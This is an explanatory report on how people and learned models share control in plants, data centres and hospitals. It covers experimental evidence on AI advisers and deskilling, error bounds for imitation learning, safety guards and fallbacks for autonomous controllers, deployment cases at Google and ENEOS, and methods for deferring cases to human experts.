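Each participant faced three faults. In the easy scenario, they had to take over from a failed pressure controller. In the medium one, they had to switch to a backup nitrogen supply that started slowly. In the hard one, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor while a flood of other alarms went off. Amazu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of 87 participants and estimated each group's chance of success:

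| Scenario | Unranked alarms, paper | Ranked alarms, paper | Ranked alarms, on-screen | Ranked, on-screen, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Medium | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Hard | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |

The AI group did best in the medium scenario, but in the hard scenario, an alarm flood, it did worse than people with ranked alarms and paper. That ordering is uncertain, because a second statistical model fitted to the same data put the AI group first in the hard scenario, at 45%. However, the second model used a single coefficient for all four groups, which assumes that each added tool pushed the results in the same direction. When the researchers compared error rates between groups directly, the only statistically significant difference was the drop in errors from ranking the alarms in the hard scenario. The experiment supports ranking alarms, but it doesn't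 establish whether the AI adviser prevented any failures.

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, compared people who had the adviser with people who had only the on-screen procedures. With the adviser, the average time to take manual control fell from 276 seconds to 107 in the easy scenario and from 267 to 63 in the medium one. The difference in the hard scenario was not significant. Participants with the adviser reported less frustration, though their overall workload scores were about the same.

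Participants with the adviser also seemed to understand less of what was happening. Observers interrupted each scenario to ask about the state of the plant, and those with the adviser scored lower. The groups did not differ on a questionnaire in which they rated their own awareness. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suspect over-reliance, since someone who works through a full procedure takes longer but learns more about the fault. Some of the gap may also come from the questions, which were not the same for everyone. The observers asked most participants which alarm to check first, usually around the sixth minute. They asked those with the adviser what its suggestion was about, sometimes as early as the second minute.

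In the first of the two statistical models, the number of alarms predicted failure better than anything else, including the scenario. Alarms may distract people into making mistakes, but mistakes also set off more alarms, so the correlation does not show which causes which. The observers' notes make distraction plausible. In the hard scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, and none of them managed to.

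### How well the pair performs

Researchers have compared people, machines and the two together in hundreds of experiments, mostly outside control rooms. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It distinguished *augmentation*, where the pair outperforms the person alone, from *synergy*, where the pair outperforms whichever of the two does better alone.

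The experiments measured performance in different units, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation,

with a small correction for small samples. The standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around the average. If people alone score 60 on average with a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of 0.64 puts the pair at 66.4.

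On average, people working with an AI scored higher than people working alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but lower than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (*g* = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). Compared with the better of the two, the combination had a *g* of −0.27 on tasks in which people choose among fixed options, as they do in most decision support, and 0.19 on tasks in which they create something. With only 34 results for creative tasks, the true effect there could easily be zero.

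The results depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When the person was stronger alone, the pair beat both, with a *g* of 0.46. When the AI was stronger alone, the pair did worse than the AI, with a *g* of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same interface for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
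| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The combined accuracy of the person and the machine equals the machine's accuracy, plus the share of cases in which the person corrected it, minus the share in which the person replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The person's changes lowered accuracy by 4 cases in every 100 with hotel reviews and raised it by 17 in every 100 with birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves, which would explain the pattern, but they did not test this directly.

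In the 2024 analysis, neither showing people how confident a model was nor explaining why it reached its answer made a significant difference to how well they used its predictions, though many designers hope these features will help.

A much larger analysis came out in October 2026. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find, screen and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. The average *g* for the person and AI together was 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) against the person alone. Only 171 results included a test of the AI alone, and for these the average *g* against the better of the person alone and the AI alone was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The two averages come from different sets of experiments, so subtracting one from the other does not show how far the AI alone outperformed people.

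The new analysis covers only generative AI, such as chatbots, and excludes simple predictive models. The older one is therefore more relevant to a sepsis score or a vibration alarm, which classify patterns. The two analyses still had similar results, even though they cover different technology and almost entirely separate sets of studies.

The 2026 analysis also found that the AI helped people more when it was better at the task than they were, and that pairs did better when they divided the work between them. The improvement over the person working alone was larger in experiments that offered explanations, contrary to the earlier result. These patterns don't prove causes, because those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

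Both analyses pool very different experiments, from doctors reading scans to online workers paid by the task, so the averages poorly predict results at any particular hospital or plant. The tasks studied may also be unrepresentative. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the automated search may have missed studies or recorded their numbers incorrectly. They checked its results by hand for only 30 papers at each stage, though a second AI agent audited more.

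### What review adds when the machine is stronger

Suppose a diagnostic system is right in 85% of hard cases and doctors working alone are right in 40%. These figures measure the system and the doctors separately, so we can't tell from them how often a doctor reviewing the system's diagnoses would be right.

We can work out how good the reviewer would have to be. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. The accuracy after review is

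*a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *as*,

so review improves accuracy only if *s* < *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*. With a machine that is right half the time, a reviewer who corrects a third of its errors can afford to spoil up to a third of its correct answers. At 85% accuracy, the same reviewer can spoil no more than about 6%. A doctor who would have solved only 40% of these cases unaided may find it hard to pick out the 15% that need changing.

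A reviewer can be worth keeping for reasons other than accuracy. A patient may tell the doctor something the model never receives, and a doctor who prevents one fatal mistake may do more good than harm even if she spoils several minor diagnoses. Vaccaro and colleagues note that comparing a person assisted by a model with the person alone makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. But a hospital that keeps the doctor because it assumes two opinions are better than one should check that assumption. In the experiments where the model outperformed the person, the two together did worse on average than the model alone.

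### When a correct prediction misleads a rational person

Decision support can do harm even without bias or inattention. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a perfectly rational decision maker who makes a worse choice after seeing a perfectly calibrated prediction.

When a model predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live, the doctor's choice of treatment depends on how the doctor believes the patients in the training data were treated. If those patients received hardly any treatment, strong treatment might extend this patient's life. If they had already received the strongest treatment available, palliative care might be kinder.

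Nyberg and colleagues' decision maker works in two steps. She first treats the prediction as evidence about earlier patients and about how well the treatment works, and updates her beliefs. She then uses those beliefs to choose a treatment. Their small worked example shows how this can go wrong. Let *X* describe the patient, *A* the dose, measured from some reference level so that it can be negative, and *Y* the outcome, where higher is better. On average,

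*Y* = *X* + *N* × *A*,

where *N* is the effect of one unit of treatment. In truth *N* is 1, and past patients received an average dose of 1. Patients with a given *X* therefore had an average outcome of *X* + 1, and that is exactly what the model predicts.

A new patient has *X* = 1, so the prediction is 2. The doctor must choose between a dose of 1 and a dose of 0, and she will treat if she expects a gain of more than 0.5. Before seeing the prediction, her best guess is that *N* is 1, though she is unsure. She would therefore treat, and the average outcome would be 2.

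Now suppose her only mistake is being certain that past patients received an average dose of −1. She then believes the prediction must equal 1 + *N* × (−1). When she sees a prediction of 2, she concludes that *N* is −1 and the treatment is harmful. She withholds it, and the average outcome drops to 1.

She needed to know how doctors had treated the earlier patients, and a more accurate model would not have provided that information. If past doses really had averaged −1 and the treatment were harmful, the model would have made the same predictions, equally well calibrated. If someone had told her that the average dose was 1, she would have solved 2 = 1 + *N* × 1, concluded that the treatment works, and given it.

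In larger simulations, seeing the prediction improved outcomes when the decision maker was wrong only about the treatment's effect, because it led her to correct that mistake. When she was wrong about past treatment, she could end up worse off than with no model. All these results come from simulated data with simple linear relationships and a single prediction, and no real doctors took part. Real doctors may never consider what a prediction implies about past treatment, in which case they would avoid this mistake but also miss the benefit.

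Nyberg and colleagues recommend full documentation and training for users, and suggest asking future users what they believe about past treatment before a hospital installs a model. For the compressor, one line on the screen might be enough. The 4.8% would be much less dangerous to a newcomer if it came with a note that operators had cut the load in 90% of those episodes.

### Skill without the machine

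An operator's own judgment may also change after months of working with a model. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the video. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. In the three months after it arrived, they found at least one in 145 of 648 colonoscopies done without it, or 22.4%. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

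One possible explanation is that the doctors had got used to waiting for the marks. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". They distinguish it from automation bias, which they describe as a lapse of judgment over a particular suggestion. Reallocation happens slowly, as people practise a task less because a tool does it reliably. They do not think this is harmful in itself, provided that doctors keep the skills they need for when the tool fails. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter printed beside theirs, are more worried. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors moved their eyes less over the bowel wall with AI assistance.

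The Polish study could not rule out other causes because it only compared the periods before and after AI was introduced. In a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that a doctor with over 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. The patients examined without AI may also have differed between the two periods. In reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues said they had meant it to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

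A prospective Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the procedures in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
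|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Their rate afterwards was still above its starting level, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each procedure. The experienced doctors hardly changed at any stage.

The two studies counted different things, so they do not directly contradict each other. The Norwegian trial was not randomised either. Its experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from the AI, so perhaps they never came to depend on it, and some of its inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at six endoscopists and found that those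 who had trained with AI did better in their later independent work, which suggests that the benefit may last.

Skill loss is therefore a reasonable worry, supported by one suggestive study. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance separately with and without the AI, and that doctors regularly practise with it switched off. Measuring performance this way would also give researchers the long-term records they lack.

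## What changes when the model acts by itself

When a model only gives advice, an operator can reject a wrong prediction before it affects the machine. In supervised or full autonomy, the model's output moves a valve or a motor directly, and the next sensor readings reflect that movement.

### From a chain to a loop

McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, describe an autonomous system as a cycle of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. A controller for the compressor would go through them like this:

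1. Sense: it reads the vibration, load and temperature.
2. Understand: it estimates what the sensors cannot measure directly, such as how worn the bearings are.
3. Decide: it applies its decision rule to choose a load.
4. Act: it moves the valve that sets the load, then returns to step 1.

Suppose a controller cuts a machine's load whenever vibration is high and restores it whenever vibration is low. If a worn bearing shakes less at reduced load, the next vibration reading will be lower partly because of the cut. The machine then looks healthy, so the controller restores full load and the shaking returns. This can go on until the bearing fails. An operator would remember that she had cut the load and would not mistake the lower reading for a repair. The controller will make that mistake unless its designers include its recent actions in its estimate of the machine's state.

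McDermid and colleagues analyse the second and third steps, understanding and deciding, separately because either can fail while the other works. *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) applies this idea to a driverless shuttle approaching a roundabout. If the shuttle enters because its sensors missed a cyclist, the fault lies in understanding. If the shuttle brakes hard when the roundabout is empty, the car behind may hit it, so stopping is not always safe.

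### What goes when the operator goes

When an automatic controller acts on the bearing alarm, the plant loses the operator's own inspections as a second source of information. It also loses the savings from those inspections, unless someone installs another sensor whose errors are independent of the first sensor's.

The system also loses someone who knows things about the world that nobody thought to program. Osborne and colleagues give the example of an office robot that does not allow for blind corners or water on the floor, or fails to detect a glass door. In conventional plants, people have always dealt with such surprises, and safety engineers have relied on this. Without an operator, the designers have to foresee the surprises or give the system a safe response to those they miss.

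The third loss is the time a recommendation spends waiting for approval. If an absurd recommendation sits on a screen for two minutes, someone may notice it before it is carried out. When a controller acts at once, people can notice only the consequences. This loss is easy to mistake for a gain because removing the wait makes every decision faster.

In return, the plant gets fast responses and constant monitoring. The controller checks the compressor as thoroughly at four in the morning as at noon, and it can coordinate several valves at once. Its consistency helps engineers reproduce and correct a fault, but until they correct it, the controller repeats the fault every time the same readings occur.

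### How small errors grow

One way to build a controller is *imitation learning*, which trains a model to copy an expert's actions. Engineers might record what good operators do with the compressor and fit a model that predicts their next move. They can test how often it predicts correctly, but only in situations that those operators got into. Once the model is acting by itself and makes a mistake, it may face a situation that the operators never allowed to develop, and the records contain no example of how to get out of it.

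Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can matter. Let *e* be the model's average error rate per step in the situations the expert encounters, and *T* the number of steps. Each step costs between 0 and 1. The chances of making a first mistake, added up over all the steps, come to at most *eT*. After that mistake the worst possible result is a cost of 1 at every remaining step, and there are at most *T* of those. The extra cost compared with the expert is therefore at most

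*eT* × *T* = *eT*².

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 10. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the bound would be *eT*, or 0.1. Doubling the number of steps quadruples the first bound to 40 and doubles the second to 0.2.

The bound is only an upper limit. If the first mistake spoiled that step and every later one, the average cost over 100 steps would be about 4.9. A plant controller that makes one decision every 15 minutes makes 3,360 in 35 days. The bound for that many decisions is over 11,000, which is uninformative because it is more than three times the largest possible cost.

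The bound leaves out recovery from errors. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) defines *u* as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most *ueT*, provided that *e* now measures errors in the situations the model itself creates. If *u* is 3 for the compressor, the bound for 100 steps falls from 10 to 0.3.

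Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger to get a low error rate in those situations. The model runs the task, the expert marks what she would have done in each situation it reached, and the engineers add her answers to the training data and fit the model again. After several rounds, the data include the model's typical mistakes and the expert's corrections. They tested DAgger on a racing game and on *Super Mario Bros.*, where crashes do no damage. A plant would need a simulator, since few managers would let a half-trained controller risk damaging a real compressor to collect an operator's corrections.

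Later work showed that plain copying sometimes works better than its reputation suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studied models trained with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to what the expert did. It proved that such a model's shortfall relative to the expert grows at most in proportion to *T*, and need not grow at all if the total reward has a fixed range however long the task lasts. The result requires that the expert always act the same way in the same situation, that one rule serve for every step, and that the family of models include the expert's rule. Operators on different shifts probably fail the first condition, and the quadratic growth can return when experts are inconsistent.

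Imitation errors can be much worse when the controls are continuous. A valve can be open by any amount, so a copy almost never matches the expert exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed systems in which every disturbance dies away by itself and the expert's behaviour is smooth and predictable. Even so, the error of any similarly smooth copy grows exponentially with the length of the task. The demonstrations fit two different systems, and a policy that imitates the expert well will destabilise one of them. In a simulation of such a system, leaving the controls at zero or moving them at random eventually did better than every learned policy.

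These are worst cases built for a proof. When Foster and colleagues tested a simulated walking robot with continuous controls, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the walk. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that copying works when the expert's demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. If the system itself is unstable, though, errors can grow exponentially under any method that learns only from demonstrations.

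Robotics has a remedy for compounding error called *action chunking*, in which the model plans several actions from one observation and carries them all out before taking a new observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies it alongside deliberately varied demonstrations. In 90 simulated tasks, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues found part of the reason chunking helps (*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, 2026). A human demonstrator's action was easiest to predict from the scene ten time steps earlier. A model that chose each action from an observation that old did as well as chunking on those tasks, partly because its errors compounded less. Chunking suits a robot arm better than it would suit a compressor that may need an emergency stop between observations.

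### One model at many sites

A model acting by itself can also make the same error at many sites at once. Suppose 50 plants run the same type of compressor, and a cold spell makes the vibration sensors read low. If each plant has its own operator with an independent 10% chance of being misled, about 5 plants will make the mistake. Now suppose all 50 use one model, and there is a 10% chance that its training left it unable to handle the cold. The average is still 5, but there is a 90% chance that no plant makes the mistake and a 10% chance that all 50 do. A gas network can probably do without 5 compressors for a day, but losing 50 could shut it down.

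McDermid and colleagues point out that engineers must still look for single points of failure in autonomous systems, and a shared model is one. A second copy adds no protection because it will make the same error. In medicine, a fault in the software that renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot could likewise affect every patient whose record triggers it. However, engineers need to correct a shared model only once, and after an accident at one site, the update can prevent the same accident at other sites if it reaches them in time. Installing a new version at a few sites first limits the damage from a bad update, but it doesn't protect against a cold spell that reaches every site on the same night.

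### Four guards and their gaps

Engineers do not expect a learned controller to be right every time, so they put other protections around it.

The first step is to define an operating range, the conditions in which there is reason to think the system is safe. McDermid and colleagues call this the operational domain model. For a road vehicle, it includes road layouts, weather and the other people likely to be nearby. London's Docklands Light Railway has run automatically with a good safety record in a tightly controlled range, with barriers to keep people off the tracks and signals to control every train. On an open road or in an old plant, the list of conditions is never complete. McDermid and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a system will always stay inside its range, so they require a plan for when it leaves, including cases where nobody can sensibly take over.

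The second guard is a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs or low confidence. For example, Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a power-grid agent that alerts the operators in advance when its confidence in its actions is low. But a wrong input can still look familiar, since a loose sensor may produce ordinary numbers. Such a monitor also wouldn't have caught the model that predicted a 4.8% risk for shaking compressors, because its data included 1,000 of them.

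Monitoring outcomes would have caught the problem. If the engineers reviewed the high-vibration episodes in batches of 20, they would expect about one failure per batch at 4.8% but would see about six at 30%. An alarm set to go off at four or more failures would do so in 89% of batches at the higher rate and about 1% at the lower. However, several compressors would break before the first alarm.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), describing learned control of cooling systems, distinguishes limits on actions from limits on future sensor readings. Designers can guarantee that a controller stays within limits on its actions by making forbidden settings impossible to select, but they can only predict whether future readings will stay within limits. For example, software can block any command to open a valve past 80%, but whether the room stays below 25 degrees also depends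 on the weather and whether someone leaves the door open. Limits on actions also do little to prevent harmful inaction. The controller that left 1,000 shaking compressors at full load would not have violated a limit on how far it could move a valve.

The last safeguard is a simpler controller that takes over when a monitor detects a problem. It may run the process less efficiently, but engineers can analyse its few rules thoroughly or rely on its long track record. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) goes further and uses a trusted rule-based policy as a constant reference. The learned controller must satisfy its performance guarantee at every moment, not only on average. Proposed uses include data-centre cooling, where overheating can damage equipment and interrupt services.

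A fallback has to take over while it can still prevent harm. If the compressor's vibration takes two minutes to subside after the load is cut, the monitor has to switch two minutes before the vibration would reach the danger level. Switching early gives up some of the learned controller's advantage, but switching late may leave the simple controller with a problem it wasn't designed to handle. The fallback also needs working sensors, so a sensor fault that causes the learned controller to make errors may affect the fallback too.

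### The operator as a backup

In supervised autonomy, a person is one of the system's fallbacks. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the weakness of this arrangement in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a job because they regard the operator as unreliable, and then leave the operator the parts they don't know how to automate. Those parts are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

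Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Taking over from an automatic controller is hard because it requires manual skill, which fades without practice, and a sense of what the process has been doing, which operators get from controlling it. A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, as a bearing wears, the controller may keep the vibration normal by reducing the load a little more each hour, until it can't reduce it any further. The operator then has to take over when the machine is in its worst condition and she knows least about it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which hardly ever needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

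Later evidence on takeovers supports her. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. They took about 2 to 26 seconds, and generally longer if they had been reading. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels more than 700 metres in 26 seconds. In the simulated formaldehyde plant, people without the AI adviser often needed several minutes. There may be time for that in a chemical process, but there seldom is on the road.

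In 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but that the software never identified her as a pedestrian and was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking down until about a second before the collision, which left too little time to intervene.

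An early warning, like the one from the grid agent, gives the operator time to understand the situation, but it cannot help when the system is wrong but reports high confidence. Regular manual practice addresses the loss of skill, though it requires running the process by hand some of the time. Data centres also face this problem. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) reports that only 40% of operators see reducing human error as a potential benefit of AI, down 11 percentage points from 2025.

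### From advice to control in Google's data centres

In 2016 Google's subsidiary DeepMind built a decision-support system that recommended settings for data-centre cooling equipment, and Google (2016) reported that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. The operators learned new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But they found that the recommendations took too much effort to carry out, and asked whether the system could do it itself.

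By August 2018, the system was controlling data centre cooling by itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how, every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors, uses neural networks to predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature, and sends the best permitted combination to the data centre.

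The design includes most of the guards described above. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence. It checks the rest against the operators' safety limits, and the local control system checks them again. If the AI breaks a limit, control passes smoothly to a neutral state, with conventional rules as the backup. An operator can also switch the AI off at any time. Google kept the AI to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

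Cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline when direct control began and about 30% better nine months later. The 2016 figure of 40% is a maximum and the 30% is an average, so the difference between them is not evidence that savings fell when operators stopped carrying out the model's choices. The figures also do not show how much direct control added, because measuring that would require running the same model with and without people carrying out its choices.

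*Reinforcement learning* trains a controller by trial and error to maximise a score. In 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* reported live trials by DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane at two other facilities, with energy savings of about 9% and 13%. The 2026 survey counts these trials as two field experiments, not a lasting deployment. It does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because that system may instead have predicted the results of possible actions and picked the best, as Gamble and Gao describe.

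It is unclear whether the 2018 controller is still running. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports that the energy overhead of its data centres in 2025 was 9% of what the computers used, but does not credit learned cooling control for this. Latitude Media's undated *How Google's data centers are bending the efficiency curve* mentions AI models that fine-tune cooling, but these may be a different system. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls the old 40% result the industry's best-known benchmark, and warns that such figures are often not comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site can save.

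Other data-centre operators remain wary of giving up control. In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, 31% of respondents trusted AI to control equipment settings and 16% were comfortable with automated configuration changes (reported by Denise Dubie in Network World).

### A distillation column in Japan

The chemical company ENEOS Materials has used a learned controller to run a distillation column at its Yokkaichi plant for more than four years. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Before that, operators had to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, because conventional automatic control could not hold the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat.

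Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how ENEOS and its supplier, Yokogawa, let a learned controller operate the plant's valves. They built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it by reinforcement learning. Engineers then reviewed the controller's behaviour and sent it back for more training if they could not explain an action or see the energy benefit. For the next six months, the controller only recommended settings, and operators entered the ones they accepted. It began moving the valves itself only after this period, within fixed limits and with the plant's existing alarms and automatic safety shutdowns still active.

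Training in a simulator addresses the problem behind Ross and Bagnell's bound, because the controller is trained on the results of its own mistakes before it is used in the plant. It does not help where the simulator differs from the real column, which is one reason for the six months of advice.

The first long run lasted 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. Over the following year, according to Yokogawa (2023), the controller kept working while outside temperatures varied by about 40°C, and it used 40% less steam than manual control had. The company formally adopted it in March 2023. By 2026, according to Control Global, it had run through regular shutdowns and maintenance without a problem traced to the model. The 40% saving is relative to people turning valves every 15 minutes, so it combines the benefit of automating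 the job with whatever learning added.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators telephoned a colleague several times during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never considered. They held back, which turned out to be right. In a real fault, though, the phone call would have taken up time, and operators who have seen strange actions turn out well may be slower to stop one that is wrong.

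The staff think the fallback is simple because they can stop the AI and return to normal operation. At this column, normal operation meant an experienced person adjusting two valves every 15 minutes. After four years of automatic control, fewer people at the plant will have done that recently, so the fallback depends on the kind of skill that Bainbridge expected to fade.

Yokogawa has since used the same algorithm on a larger process. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated controllers were running acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers were trained on a simulator and then rolled out in three phases. In early results, the process used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity, and it needed far fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

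## Dividing cases between operator and machine

An operator who approves every recommendation spends most of her time on cases the machine would have got right anyway, but if the machine acts on every case, no person can step in when it can't handle one. Under *deferral*, the machine decides some cases by itself and passes the rest to a person according to a set rule. Online platforms moderate content this way, with an algorithm removing the obviously unacceptable posts and human moderators judging the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs who divided the work tended to do better, but a bad rule for dividing it can make the pair perform worse than the machine alone.

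### Refusing uncertain cases

The oldest rule considers only how sure the machine is. Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper, supposes that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and passing the case on costs *c*. If the machine gives its best answer a probability *p*, answering costs 1 − *p* on average. It should therefore answer only when 1 − *p* is less than *c*, or

*p* > 1 − *c*.

In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), *c* is 0.2, so the machine answers only when its confidence is above 80%. For yes-or-no questions, *c* has to be below 0.5 because tossing a coin gives an average loss of 0.5, and with a larger *c* guessing would be better than declining to answer.

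*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for a machine to decline to decide a case, ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous when similar cases in the records turned out differently, and more data may not help if the machine lacks the measurement that would separate them. A case is novel when it resembles nothing in the records. Some models can recognise only one of the two. A decision tree, for example, learns where the outcomes overlap but not what ordinary data look like, so it will classify a bizarre reading rather than reject it.

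Chow's rule is optimal only if *p* is the true probability. Real models only estimate *p*, and Hendrickx and colleagues advise against using the rule with estimates. They prefer to set the threshold from measured error rates. Even a well-calibrated *p* can describe the wrong thing. The model that predicted a 4.8% failure rate for shaking compressors gave each one a 95.2% chance of surviving, so Chow's rule with *c* at 0.2 would have passed none of them to an operator.

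### Who is better at the hard cases

Chow's rule also assumes that passing a case on costs the same every time, as if the person were equally good at everything. Suppose a machine classifies 1,000 scans (an invented example). It is right on 99% of the 700 easy ones and 70% of the 300 hard ones, and its stated confidence matches those figures. With *c* at 0.2, it keeps the easy scans and defers the hard ones:

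| | Easy scans right | Hard scans right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine decides everything | 693 | 210 | 903 |
| Hard scans go to a person who is right on 85% of them | 693 | 255 | 948 |
| Hard scans go to a person who is right on 65% of them | 693 | 195 | 888 |

Deferring to the better person gains 45 right answers, with nearly seven consultations for each, while deferring to the weaker person loses 15. The machine's uncertainty is the same in both cases, so it is not the right criterion by itself. The hospital also has to know how well the person would do on the same scans.

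A person's average accuracy is also not enough to decide which cases to send them. Suppose the weaker reader is right on 95% of 100 hard scans showing a condition she specialises in, and on 50% of the other 200, which still averages 65%. If the machine is right on 70% of both groups, sending her only the scans in her speciality gives 693 + 95 + 140 = 928 right answers. That is 25 more than the machine gets alone, even though she is less accurate than the machine on hard scans overall.

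Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced *learning to defer*, which trains the machine on the person's past decisions as well as on the right answers. They proved that the older approach is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same on every example. In their illustration, a model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, but it should still answer those cases itself if the doctor is even worse at them. Similarly, if a doctor's decisions are unfair to some group of patients, a less biased model should defer that group's cases less often.

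*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that, when all errors are equally bad, the best possible rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely as the machine to be right on the case. It also gives a practical way to train a model to follow this rule. The model gets an extra output, "defer", alongside its possible answers, and assigns the outputs weights that sum to 1. Training increases the weight on the right answer and, whenever the person was also right, the weight on "defer". If *a* is the chance that the machine's best answer is right and *b* the chance that the person is right, an ideally trained model gives that answer a weight of *a*/(1 + *b*) and "defer" a weight of *b*/(1 + *b*). For a hard scan and the 85% reader, these weights are 0.38 and 0.46, so the model defers. For a reader who is right on 65% of hard scans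 of all kinds, they are 0.42 and 0.39, so the model answers.

When a model is too simple to learn everything, training it together with the deferral rule can work better than training it first, estimating the person's accuracy separately and comparing the two. Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which the person classifies the larger of two groups perfectly. A simple model trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on each, while one trained with the deferral rule can leave the larger group to the person and fit the smaller one well.

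The 2020 method's guarantee assumes a model flexible enough to represent the best rule. According to *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), later researchers showed that the method can miss a perfect division of the cases even when the chosen family of models contains one, which started a search for training methods without that flaw. Others extended deferral to several experts, who may be people or other models in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025). In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), each case goes to the expert with the lowest expected cost, including a consultation fee.

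All these methods need records in which someone can mark each decision right or wrong. A later biopsy can show whether a scan was read correctly, but when a compressor keeps running after a load cut, nobody can observe whether it would have failed without the cut.

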